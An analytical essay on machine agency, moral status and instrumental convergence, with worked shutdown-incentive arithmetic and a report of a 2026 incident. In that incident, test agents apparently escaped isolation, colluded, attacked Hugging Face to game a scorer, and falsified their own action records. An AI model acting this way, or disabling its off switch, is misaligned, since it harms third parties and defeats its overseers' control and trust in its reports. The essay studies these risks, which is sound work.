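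According to Gunkel and Cripe's *Apocalypse Not* (2014), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that a robot that follows moral rules without compassion would resemble a psychopath. It might behave well in ordinary situations but still be unable to tell what is valuable. This is a good reason not to trust rules alone, but it doesn't show that feeling would help, since people with plenty of feeling also do terrible things.

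### Moral status as a design decision

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that people must decide, rather than discover, whether machines are moral agents or patients. People design their machines and, over time, their ethics, so they have to choose both what status to give machines and what kind of machines to build. She concludes that "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." If a company could make a cleaning robot that dreads the scrapheap, for example, Bryson thinks it should leave out the dread rather than debate what it would then owe the robot.

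Bryson sets a fairly low bar for moral action. For her, an action is moral if the agent could have done something else, if its society considers one of the options better than the others, and if the agent can recognise that option and act on the knowledge. By this definition, even a well-trained dog can act morally. Bryson says people can certainly program machines to recognise acceptable behaviour, so the third condition doesn't rule machines out.

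For Bryson, the obstacle to machine agency is freedom. She takes from Dennett the idea that people call an action free when they have no better explanation than the agent's own responsibility. For a machine to act "of its own volition", its makers would have to obscure its workings so thoroughly that they could no longer predict it and could only apply sanctions until it learned to behave. She didn't think neural networks were this obscure, because researchers understand the general principles of training them. But a developer can understand those principles and still be unable to predict what a particular model will do. Developers also now routinely reward a model's good answers and penalise its bad ones, which is uncomfortably close to what she described. She could still say that they chose to build it like that and must answer for the choice, just as she holds a dog's owner guilty of negligence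 or manslaughter, though not murder, if the dog kills a child.

Bryson argues against building machines that people would have obligations to. People would gain little from doing so except flattery, though she allows that in the long run it might be a simpler way to control a very complex intelligence. They might spend money their children needed on a robot, or blame a robot for deaths in a war when they should have blamed a politician. Machines would also be better off if nobody made them long for status or fear extinction. She therefore thinks people can stay agnostic about whether machines feel anything, as long as they don't build in motives that involve suffering.

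Bryson assumes that an ethical system should be coherent and that, where possible, people should avoid disrupting existing norms. The preference for existing norms is open to challenge, since ending slavery and giving women the vote disrupted many of them. She also assumes that developers know how to build AI that doesn't suffer, citing as evidence that no existing system does. Most experts would probably have agreed in 2016, but someone agnostic about machine feelings can't be sure. Bryson considered the possibility that useful intelligence requires pain and social ambition, but saw no evidence for it. She said that if someone demonstrated it, society should stop and deliberate before going further.

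### Where Brooks and Bryson disagree

In a passage from *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that Gunkel and Cripe quote, Brooks noted that science-fiction robots had desires, fears and pride, while real ones did not. He predicted that this boundary would fall "in just twenty years". By 2014, when he made his forecast about the lizard, he still thought machines with feelings were possible but no longer expected them that soon.

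Brooks also wrote in the book that people could go on using most robots as they use dishwashers, without any moral concern. But he warned that with robots that have emotions, "we had better be careful just what we build," because people might end up liking them and would then be responsible for their welfare, as they are for their children's.

Bryson often insists that machines are only artefacts, but she doesn't rule out a machine that is a genuine agent. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* grants that AI which meets today's requirements for moral agency or patiency "may be technically possible". So she and Brooks disagree less about what engineers could build than about whether a machine could gain moral status without anyone deciding that it should. Brooks thinks that people might make a robot, grow fond of it and find that they have obligations to it. Bryson thinks this can't happen as long as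 designers and lawmakers do their jobs, because a machine acquires moral status only if people build it to qualify and then agree to grant it.

Bryson also distrusts the feelings that Brooks relies on. She names him and Dennett among those who would let intuition decide what people owe to robots, and replies that people have the same intuitions about plush toys and that companies selling robots or weapons can exploit these intuitions. The experiments on moral concern support her, since displays of emotion are among the things that most increase it and are easy to manufacture. But Brooks's word "careful" raises a difficulty for Bryson. If developers can't tell what training has put into a model, they might give it something like a fear of being switched off without choosing to. Then their only way to avoid creating a moral patient would be not to build the model.

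### The five cases compared

None of these writers discusses all five cases, so many of the verdicts in the table are inferences from each writer's requirements. The columns for Floridi and Sanders and for Bryson concern moral agency, and the others concern genuine agency.

| Case | Searle | Brooks | Dennett and List | Floridi and Sanders | Bryson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely; its wiring explains it just as well | No; it can't change its own rules | No |
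| Roomba | No | Slightly | Yes, for cleaning | Doubtful; it hardly learns | No |
| Chess program | No; its symbols mean nothing to it | No; it knows nothing beyond the board | Yes, for chess | No; its moves do no moral good or harm | No |
| Company | Only its members are agents | Unclear; only its members have bodies | Yes | Yes | Only as a legal convention |
| AI agent of 2026 | No | Not without a grasp of the wider world | Yes, as far as its goals explain what it does | Yes | Possibly, but people shouldn't treat it as one |

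Companies are the most revealing case because people say that a company wants to enter a market or knew about a defect, though hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Searle held that such intentions exist only in the minds of individuals. List, in earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argued that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. For example, three directors might each be willing to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but not profitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but not safe. If they vote on each question separately, a majority votes that the product is safe and a majority votes that it is profitable, so the company launches it even though two of the three directors would have rejected it.

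The company's decision therefore isn't simply the majority opinion of its members. Anyone who accepts that the company is an agent can't deny that the shop owner's software is one just because it isn't conscious. Searle could still answer that a company, unlike a server, is made up of conscious people and relies on their understanding.

### Legal persons and Gunkel's reply

The law already treats companies as persons, and in February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider doing something similar for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, opposed the idea in an article later that year. Bryson gives a short account of it in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*

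They accept that a legislature could create electronic persons. Legal personality is a useful fiction, a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant in whole or in part. New Zealand has granted some of them to a river. But they worry about who would benefit. They describe the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to control the world tin market. It ran up large debts, and the price of tin collapsed. When its creditors went to the English courts, they found that the Council had no money and that its member states did not have to pay. A firm could avoid liability in the same way by assigning its riskiest business to a robot with almost no money.

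Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for what the company does, but they rarely do, and an autonomous robot might have no owner. A court also can't do much to the robot itself. Bryson argues that human justice is designed for societies of organisms like us. Prison deters people because they hate losing years of their lives, so it wouldn't deter a program that can wait indefinitely without losing anything.

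This is a strong argument against the Parliament's proposal, but it doesn't rule out every form of legal standing. For example, a law could require the manufacturer to insure the robot and keep the manufacturer liable for anything beyond the insurance. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars favour limited standing for the riskiest systems because it could make liability easier to assign and deter careless design, while others fear the same liability shield that Bryson does. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* discusses the law professor Nadia Batenka's proposal for a sliding scale of legal personhood instead of an all-or-nothing status. Some US states have declared that AI is not a legal person. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, their legislators used genetics as the test, an idea they took from laws about embryos, and no machine could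 pass that test, whatever its abilities.

In a chapter with the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that people own robots completely, determine their goals and should not give them responsibility for what they do. Her best-known critic is the philosopher David Gunkel. Gunkel and Cripe call the argument persuasive because it rests on the familiar idea that technology is only a tool, but they object that Bryson deliberately creates a new class of slaves and then declares this morally justified.

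Bryson used "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own, and she thinks a servant need not be a person. Slavery is wrong because slaves are people, so the objection works only if robots might be people too. Gunkel can point out that societies have often been wrong about who deserves moral consideration. The foreword notes that ethics once excluded foreigners, women and animals. But nobody designed those groups, and Bryson proposes that we avoid making robots that it would be unfair to exclude.

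Gunkel and Cripe also argue that machines can no longer be understood as tools. They write that no human being was in control during the flash crash of 2010, and that nobody knows whom or what to blame. But it doesn't follow that the trading programs are to blame, since people wrote them and connected them to the market. If nobody could trace what happened, the obvious remedy is better records. Bryson helped write British principles for robotics, published in 2011, under which it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is for a car.

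Gunkel's later book *Robot Rights* makes a more original reply. According to the Times Higher Education review *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, he examines four positions, which combine whether robots can have rights with whether they should, and finds none of them satisfactory. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he suggests putting "should" before "can", so that people's encounters with robots come before any theory of what robots are. This is closer to Bryson's position than it sounds, since neither depends on discovering a mind inside the machine. But Gunkel would let the encounter guide people, and a manufacturer can design the encounter, for example by giving the robot large eyes and a frightened voice.

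## Whether a machine without genuine agency can be dangerous

Some sceptics argue that machines can't be a threat because they lack genuine agency and so have no real motives. Brooks and Searle each published a version of this argument in the autumn of 2014, during the debate over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Malice and motive

In an essay for Robohub, Brooks argued that to be evil towards people, a machine would need intent and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour. He thought deep learning provided neither, so he called worrying about "AI that will be intentionally evil to us" fear-mongering. His examples of evil machines were the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, which decide that they can't trust people to run things and start murdering them.

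Brooks's argument is a good reply to the films. But he considered only malevolent machines and wrote as though ruling them out also ruled out dangerous ones. His argument was also about timing, since he thought machines might acquire intentions one day.

Searle's version has no time limit. Searle (2014), in *What Your Computer Can’t Know*, reviewed Bostrom's book for the *New York Review of Books*. His argument runs roughly like this:

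1. A superintelligent computer would be a danger in its own right only if it had a real motive for destroying us.
2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. A computer isn't conscious just because it runs a program.
4. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us by themselves are not a real danger.

Searle wrote that such machines would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight, and that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly an aeroplane or drive a car.

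That last concession damages the argument, because a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious can also crash one and kill its passengers. A reader could accept everything Searle says about the Chinese room and still reject step 1.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, objects that Searle has his priorities reversed, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He quotes Searle's remark that if a machine's inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Searle was writing about attempts to build an artificial brain. Inner processes do matter to someone trying to reproduce a mind, but a person deciding whether to let a machine run a power station has to care about what it does.

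### Badly specified objectives

The AI researcher Stuart Russell answered Brooks and others in a comment that MIRI reproduces. His main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". By high-quality decisions he meant actions that score well on an objective, which a person has presumably specified. The first problem he saw was that this objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to define. The second was that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because doing so helps it succeed at its task.

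Russell explained the first problem by noting that if a system can adjust n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a company might score a scheduling program on how many parcels its vans deliver each day, and let it adjust the routes, loading times and drivers' breaks. Breaks don't appear in the score but use up time, so the program would score highest by removing them all, which requires no hostility towards drivers.

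Machine learning has produced many small examples of systems earning reward in ways their designers did not intend. Thorstad describes a system that researchers rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the red brick upside down instead of stacking it.

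In 2012, faulty code in the trading programs of the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million. MIRI uses this case to argue that software can do serious damage by efficiently doing something its programmers never intended. It also compares an indifferent AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at getting limited resources.

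Searle pointed out that Deep Blue didn't know it was playing chess. MIRI replies by imagining someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue can crush them. This person needs to know which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how good they are, not whether it is literally playing chess. Bostrom wrote that his definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness. Unlike Searle, he thought a machine could have true intentionality, but he added that this seemed irrelevant to the concerns of his book. According to MIRI, Searle's review of the book doesn't mention these passages.

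The replies refute step 1 of Searle's argument and show that Brooks was wrong to treat malevolence as the only danger. But part of his second requirement, an understanding of people, still holds. Knight Capital's programs lost the firm's money without any such understanding, whereas a machine that people are trying to stop would need to predict what they will do, as a chess program predicts its opponent's replies. Brooks's requirement therefore gives some reason to doubt premise 4, that people will be unable to stop or correct the machines, but little reason to doubt that machines could do harm.

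MIRI also quotes a better objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who expect clever machines to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Bryson and Kime had said much the same. MIRI agrees that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's final goals, but replies that machines with very different final goals may still need the same means to achieve them.

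### A robot that fetches coffee

This reply is the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) mentions Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. If it stays on, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Disabling its off switch before setting out would raise that to 95 per cent. The same is true if the robot has to post a letter or count the chairs in an office, because a robot that is off can't do those things either.

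Tampering with the switch may also go wrong. Let s be the chance that someone switches off a robot that has left its switch alone, q the chance that someone catches the robot tampering and locks it in a cupboard, and g the chance that a robot nobody stops will complete its task. Tampering is then the better plan if

(1 − q)·g > (1 − s)·g

Because g cancels out, the robot should tamper whenever q is smaller than s, whatever its task. This is why people think they can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. But if q is 20 per cent, tampering cuts the robot's chance of getting the coffee to 76 per cent, and it should leave the switch alone.

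### Gallow on what a superintelligence would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. The first is that things like power and resources would be valuable for most agents to have, and the second is that most agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow finds some of the first claim plausible but says the second doesn't follow, because it can be irrational for a machine to pursue something that would help it. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

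Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources at much lower cost than people do. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer works for a robot that dislikes tampering. But q in the coffee example depends on how skilful the robot is and how closely its owner is watching, so a more skilful robot could reduce q without its desires changing.

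Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, would choose if its desires were drawn at random. He assumes that how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants any other, and that no outcome is favoured in advance. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, if its only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, it is as likely to choose one as the other.

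Biases appear when Sia has more options, or has to make several decisions in a row. Gallow finds three.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes outcomes Sia wants with ones it doesn't, so its average value is rarely the highest among the available acts.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible endings, and on Gallow's assumptions each is equally likely to be the one that Sia now wants most. Two of them are available only if it keeps its desires, so it will keep them two times out of three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which one of its authors wrote with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this item on Bostrom's list. It argues that instrumental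 rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

Finally, Sia prefers to have more choices later. In one example, it can have one of ten prizes. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Nine of the ten prizes come after the first day, so if Sia looks ahead and its desire for each prize doesn't depend on its desire for the others, there is a nine in ten chance that it will wait on the first day.

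Gallow shows that this last bias, towards having more choices, is different from a desire to survive, even though being switched off would leave Sia with no more choices. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. If Sia forms a plan and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play on the first turn, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow also points out that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents often force it to make decisions.

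He concludes that these biases don't support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it may be very unlikely to do either. Similarly, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a person's power to override a machine works against the machine's goal, whatever that goal is, so the argument doesn't need random desires. The coffee example supports this, since g cancelled out. But the paper concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what a machine will do. That also depends on how large the incentive is in that particular machine and what other goals it has.

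### Thorstad on the distance to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue these things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments establish much less.

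Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The coffee robot cared only about coffee, so it would tamper with its switch whenever the odds were good. If it also cared about its owner's wishes, g would no longer cancel out, and it might leave the switch alone even when nobody was watching.

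He then examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, a machine moves between states, each of which has a reward. In one example, the machine can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for ever. It can reach several states through the rooms, but only one by shutting down. If shutdown has the highest reward, the machine will choose it. But if someone shuffles the rewards among the states, the highest is more likely to land on one of the other states, because there are more of them. In this sense, "most" sets of rewards make the machine avoid shutdown.

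Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem bears at most on whether a machine would resist being switched off, which doesn't show that it would try to disempower humanity. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such machines would also gather resources at the expense of others. Third, having power in their model just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine could want that for a goal such as saving the whales.

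Thorstad objects by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most machines will go there and stay, which would be an easy way to make them safe. One could reply that a sophisticated machine would treat all those states as much the same, but this abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting machines to avoid shutdown.

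Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards are weak evidence of how any actual machine will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so it isn't luck that he is law-abiding. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligence with a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

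All three objections succeed against the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. But the one about shuffled rewards leaves open whether training gives machines values as dependable as Thorstad's own, which he has to assume. He offers some evidence, using Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

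A model may understand what is wrong with a plan and still carry it out. GPT-4o answered a question about an imaginary situation, in which it had nothing to lose by refusing. A better test would give a model a real task that is difficult to complete honestly and record what it does.

Tarsney takes a position between Bostrom and the critics. He thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may not help much with prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He argues that the claim is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about today's systems, but much less so about a superintelligence.

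*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) says that the critics have changed what researchers need to show without removing the safety concern. It tests for the behaviour directly, using prompts in six categories based on the supposedly convergent goals. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as convergent. This is more informative than counting imaginary goals, but like Thorstad's question to GPT-4o, it measures what models write.

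### The worm again

Bryson and Kime's favourite example, the Internet worm of 1988, is consistent with parts of both positions. It did damage that no one intended, so it supports Russell and MIRI against Brooks and Searle on the question of harm.

The case supports Bryson and Kime on responsibility, because a programmer chose to release a program that copied itself and could have tested it more carefully. Russell's argument is consistent with this. He writes about objectives that human designers specify, and a designer who specifies one badly is an obvious person to hold responsible.

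The worm doesn't settle the argument about instrumental convergence, because its author wanted it to spread. Settling it requires a case in which machines pursued something nobody had asked them to pursue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is such a case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked.

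OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that was not involved in the test.

METR found that the agents' main motive for the attack was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Unknown to the test's developers, many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to get a passing score without doing them. They soon found one, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their results. They attacked Hugging Face's systems in the hope of finding clues about how to fool this check. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched such a check on.

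The agents in this account acted without malice towards Hugging Face, and they did not need the deep understanding of people that Brooks thought a malevolent machine would require. Both of Russell's problems still appear. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack and used a score as a proxy, but the agents pursued the score itself. To do so, they also acquired access and computing resources that nobody had given them.

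Self-preservation fits less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Recruiter agents put pressure on those with little of their budget left. A defender of instrumental convergence can rightly say that an agent working for the group's success has good reason to sacrifice itself. But then, as Gallow and Tarsney would expect, nobody could have predicted whether the agents would protect themselves without knowing what they were trying to achieve.

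The attack is a serious problem for Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined anyway. They thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious, so a model can recognise what is wrong with a plan and refuse to take part.

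The attack does not weaken Thorstad's argument about the scale of the danger. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to gain control over humanity. METR did not investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The attack also ended. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face reports that it cut off their access on 13 July.

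Some agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which bears directly on Searle's argument. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Their target was the automatic scorer. But the investigators had to rely on the same records, and they found false entries in about 7 per cent of them. These entries were small, obvious tests. More thorough falsification would have misled the people reading the records, even though the agents intended only to fool a program.

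All this evidence has limits. The agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. METR had too much material for three people to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI systems that it calls often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that every removal important to the conclusions is marked in the text. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR received data that no other outsider had, so its account of the motive is the best available, but it is provisional.

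No one outside OpenAI knows how the agents came to behave like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If training often rewarded the agents for cheating, they may have cheated here from habit. Otherwise, they are more likely to have worked out for themselves that cheating and breaking into other systems would help, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

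### The sceptics' reading

Bryson and Kime could describe the same events as a series of human mistakes. People wrote a test that included impossible tasks, and connected thousands of agents to a shared system that didn't keep them apart. OpenAI told the agents to hack, and most of the activity came from a model that the company describes as "highly-persistent". Bryson and Kime have asked people since 1998 to audit AI systems as they would any other critical software, and a proper audit might have caught several of these faults.

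This reading is accurate and assigns responsibility correctly. It is also compatible with Russell's, since a badly specified objective is a human mistake and he never suggested that machines would go wrong without one. The two readings lead to different expectations about what will happen next. If the trouble lay in how one test was configured, OpenAI can fix that test, but if capable agents tend to look for unauthorised ways round obstacles, the next mistake will lead to similar trouble in a different form.

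Some evidence suggests that the problem was wider than one test. METR notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised channels to communicate during training since May. Agents also continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR didn't investigate these events, and they all happened at one company, so they can't show how common such behaviour is.

The comparison with ordinary equipment is also imperfect. If a plumber leaves a valve open, an engineer can say in advance roughly where the water will go. When OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, hundreds of them looked for ways to pass, shared what they found, and tried something else when a method failed. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from the mistake that led to it. People remain responsible for what such a system does, but they are much less able to foresee what that will be.

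### The agency that the risk argument needs

Harm requires no agency, since a falling rock can kill someone. Knight Capital's trading programs did a great deal of damage with almost no agency. They didn't search for a new way to trade when something blocked them.

In the runaway scenario, a machine pursues aims that conflict with people's interests and continues when people try to stop it. To do this, it has to bring about its outcome in varied circumstances, including ones that people have arranged to prevent it. This ability is functional agency, which a rock lacks, and the agents in the July attack had a good deal of it. Most of them also treated the safeguards around them as obstacles. To defeat people, rather than isolation and scoring systems, a machine would also need the understanding of human behaviour that Brooks describes, but only in the sense of predicting that behaviour well.

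On Dennett's account, a system has real beliefs and goals if people can predict its behaviour this well by attributing them to it, so he might say that the argument requires genuine agency after all. METR's explanation of the attack depends on the agents having a false belief about the scorer and a goal of passing the test. Searle would say that the agents only behaved as if they had that belief and goal. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences either way. Whether a machine is conscious matters for what people owe it, and whether it is a moral agent matters for whom they blame.

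Functional agency isn't enough for the scenario either. Deep Blue had it and was harmless, because it could only move chess pieces. A machine that could do much more would still need a goal that made defying people worthwhile, and Gallow and Thorstad are right that nobody can establish this by reasoning about agents in general. Researchers have to find out which goals a particular system has and how far it will go to pursue them. List's test of causal control suggests one way to do this. An engineer could give the agents from July the same impossible tasks, in a properly sealed environment, and tell some of them that nobody would score the results. If METR is right about the motive, the agents told this should give up much sooner. METR couldn't try this on the model responsible for most of the attack, because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none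 either.

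## What the sceptical views imply for which risks come first

Finding out what an AI system will do to reach its goals takes skilled people, computers and money that could go to other problems. Brooks, Bryson and Kime thought runaway AI deserved hardly any of these resources.

### What the sceptics advise

In a 2014 essay for Robohub, Brooks called worry about evil AI "an immense waste of time" and advised people to relax and get on with inventing better AI. He promised rewards at every step, with robots in homes, shops, farms and hospitals. He named no other danger to worry about instead, so his advice depends almost entirely on his estimate of how far off evil AI is.

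Bryson and Kime consider worry about ambitious machines a distraction, and want people to worry more about misuse by those who control AI. They also suspect that treating AI as a strange new source of moral puzzles helps those who profit from the status quo. The auditing they recommend could take a lot of work, since their example of good practice is crewed space flight, where engineers take such precautions even with conventional programs.

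A company that followed Brooks would hire more engineers, while one that followed Bryson and Kime would hire more auditors.

### Arguments for doing nothing

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the arguments for doing nothing into three classes. The first is that AGI is too far off to deserve attention, which was Brooks's view. Nordmann and Dennett also belong here. Nordmann, who complained about forecasts for brain interfaces, considers ethical concern a scarce resource that nobody should use on unlikely futures, and Dennett called AGI risk an "imprudent pastime". But some people who thought AGI remote still wanted the risk studied. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical about the risk but recommended more research. Richard Posner, an American judge, thought attempts to solve the problem could wait but gathering information about it should not.

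Sceptics in the second class accept that AGI will come but see little danger in it. Besides Bryson, they include Blay Whitby and Francis Heylighen. Whitby points out that the most intelligent people have not usually ended up with the most authority. Heylighen argues that a society always outthinks a single mind, and he expects superintelligence to emerge from everyone on Earth thinking together through their networks. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI could copy itself until it was a society, and might then make up most of Heylighen's "global brain".

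The third class holds that human extinction would not matter. Hugo de Garis argues that the inhabitants of one planet are irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that more intelligent machines should replace them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that this confuses intelligence with value, since a civilisation of very clever machines might contain no consciousness, friendship or humour.

They conclude that anyone who ignores the risk completely has to be confident of at least one of four things:

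1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk.
3. Very little useful work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Brooks relied on the first and came close to the third when he wrote that the science of AI had hardly begun. Bryson and Kime rely on the second.

Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AGI with asteroids to show how confident a sceptic must be to dismiss the risk entirely. Even on a pessimistic estimate, an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth once in 100,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century is about 0.1 per cent. People still generally think that asteroid defence is worth studying. The comparison is a good answer to someone who wants no work at all on runaway AI, but a weaker one to Bryson and Kime, who could accept that a little research is worthwhile and still say that far more should go to misuse.

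### A break-even probability

To compare the two problems, we need to know how likely each loss is, how large it would be, and how much the work would help. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that misuse of AI will cost the world 1 unit, and that a certain amount of effort would remove a tenth of that risk. On average, the effort saves

0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 units

Suppose also that runaway AI has a probability p of costing 1,000 units, and that the same effort would remove only a hundredth of that risk. It then saves

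0.01 × p × 1,000 = 10p units

The two savings are equal when p is 0.5 per cent. If p is higher, the effort does more good against runaway AI.

The numbers are invented, but they are not especially unfair to the sceptic. If 1,000 units represents the deaths of all 8 billion or so people now alive, 1 unit is 8 million deaths, so the example already allows for misuse that could be terrible. A p of 0.5 per cent is also quite a sceptical estimate. Someone could reach it by giving each of the argument's four premises a 27 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true.

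A sceptic therefore has to argue for a lower p, a smaller loss, or a lower estimate of what the work can achieve. The last two raise the break-even point considerably.

| Assumption changed | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Effort on misuse removes half of that risk | 2.5% |
| Runaway AI would cost 100 units | 5% |
| Effort on runaway AI removes a thousandth of that risk | 5% |
| Both of the last two | 50% |

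Brooks, Bryson and Kime all argue that runaway AI is unlikely. They might do better to argue about how much safety research can achieve, because nobody can say what fraction of the risk a year of it removes, and a thousandth is no less plausible than a hundredth.

The calculation also applies only to the next piece of work. Suppose that p is 1 per cent, so the first effort on runaway AI saves 0.1 units, and that each further effort saves half as much as the one before. The second saves 0.05 units, the same as the first effort on misuse, and the third saves only 0.025. A sensible planner would fund some work on misuse before a third effort on runaway AI. So even someone whose p is well above the break-even point has reason to divide the money, and if one problem has already received heavy spending, further money may do more good on the other.

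### Very large stakes

One objection is that this method lets anyone win the argument by naming a large enough loss. If we count all the people who might otherwise live in future, the loss from runaway AI might be a billion units instead of 1,000, and the break-even p falls to one in 200 million. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is above or below that. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

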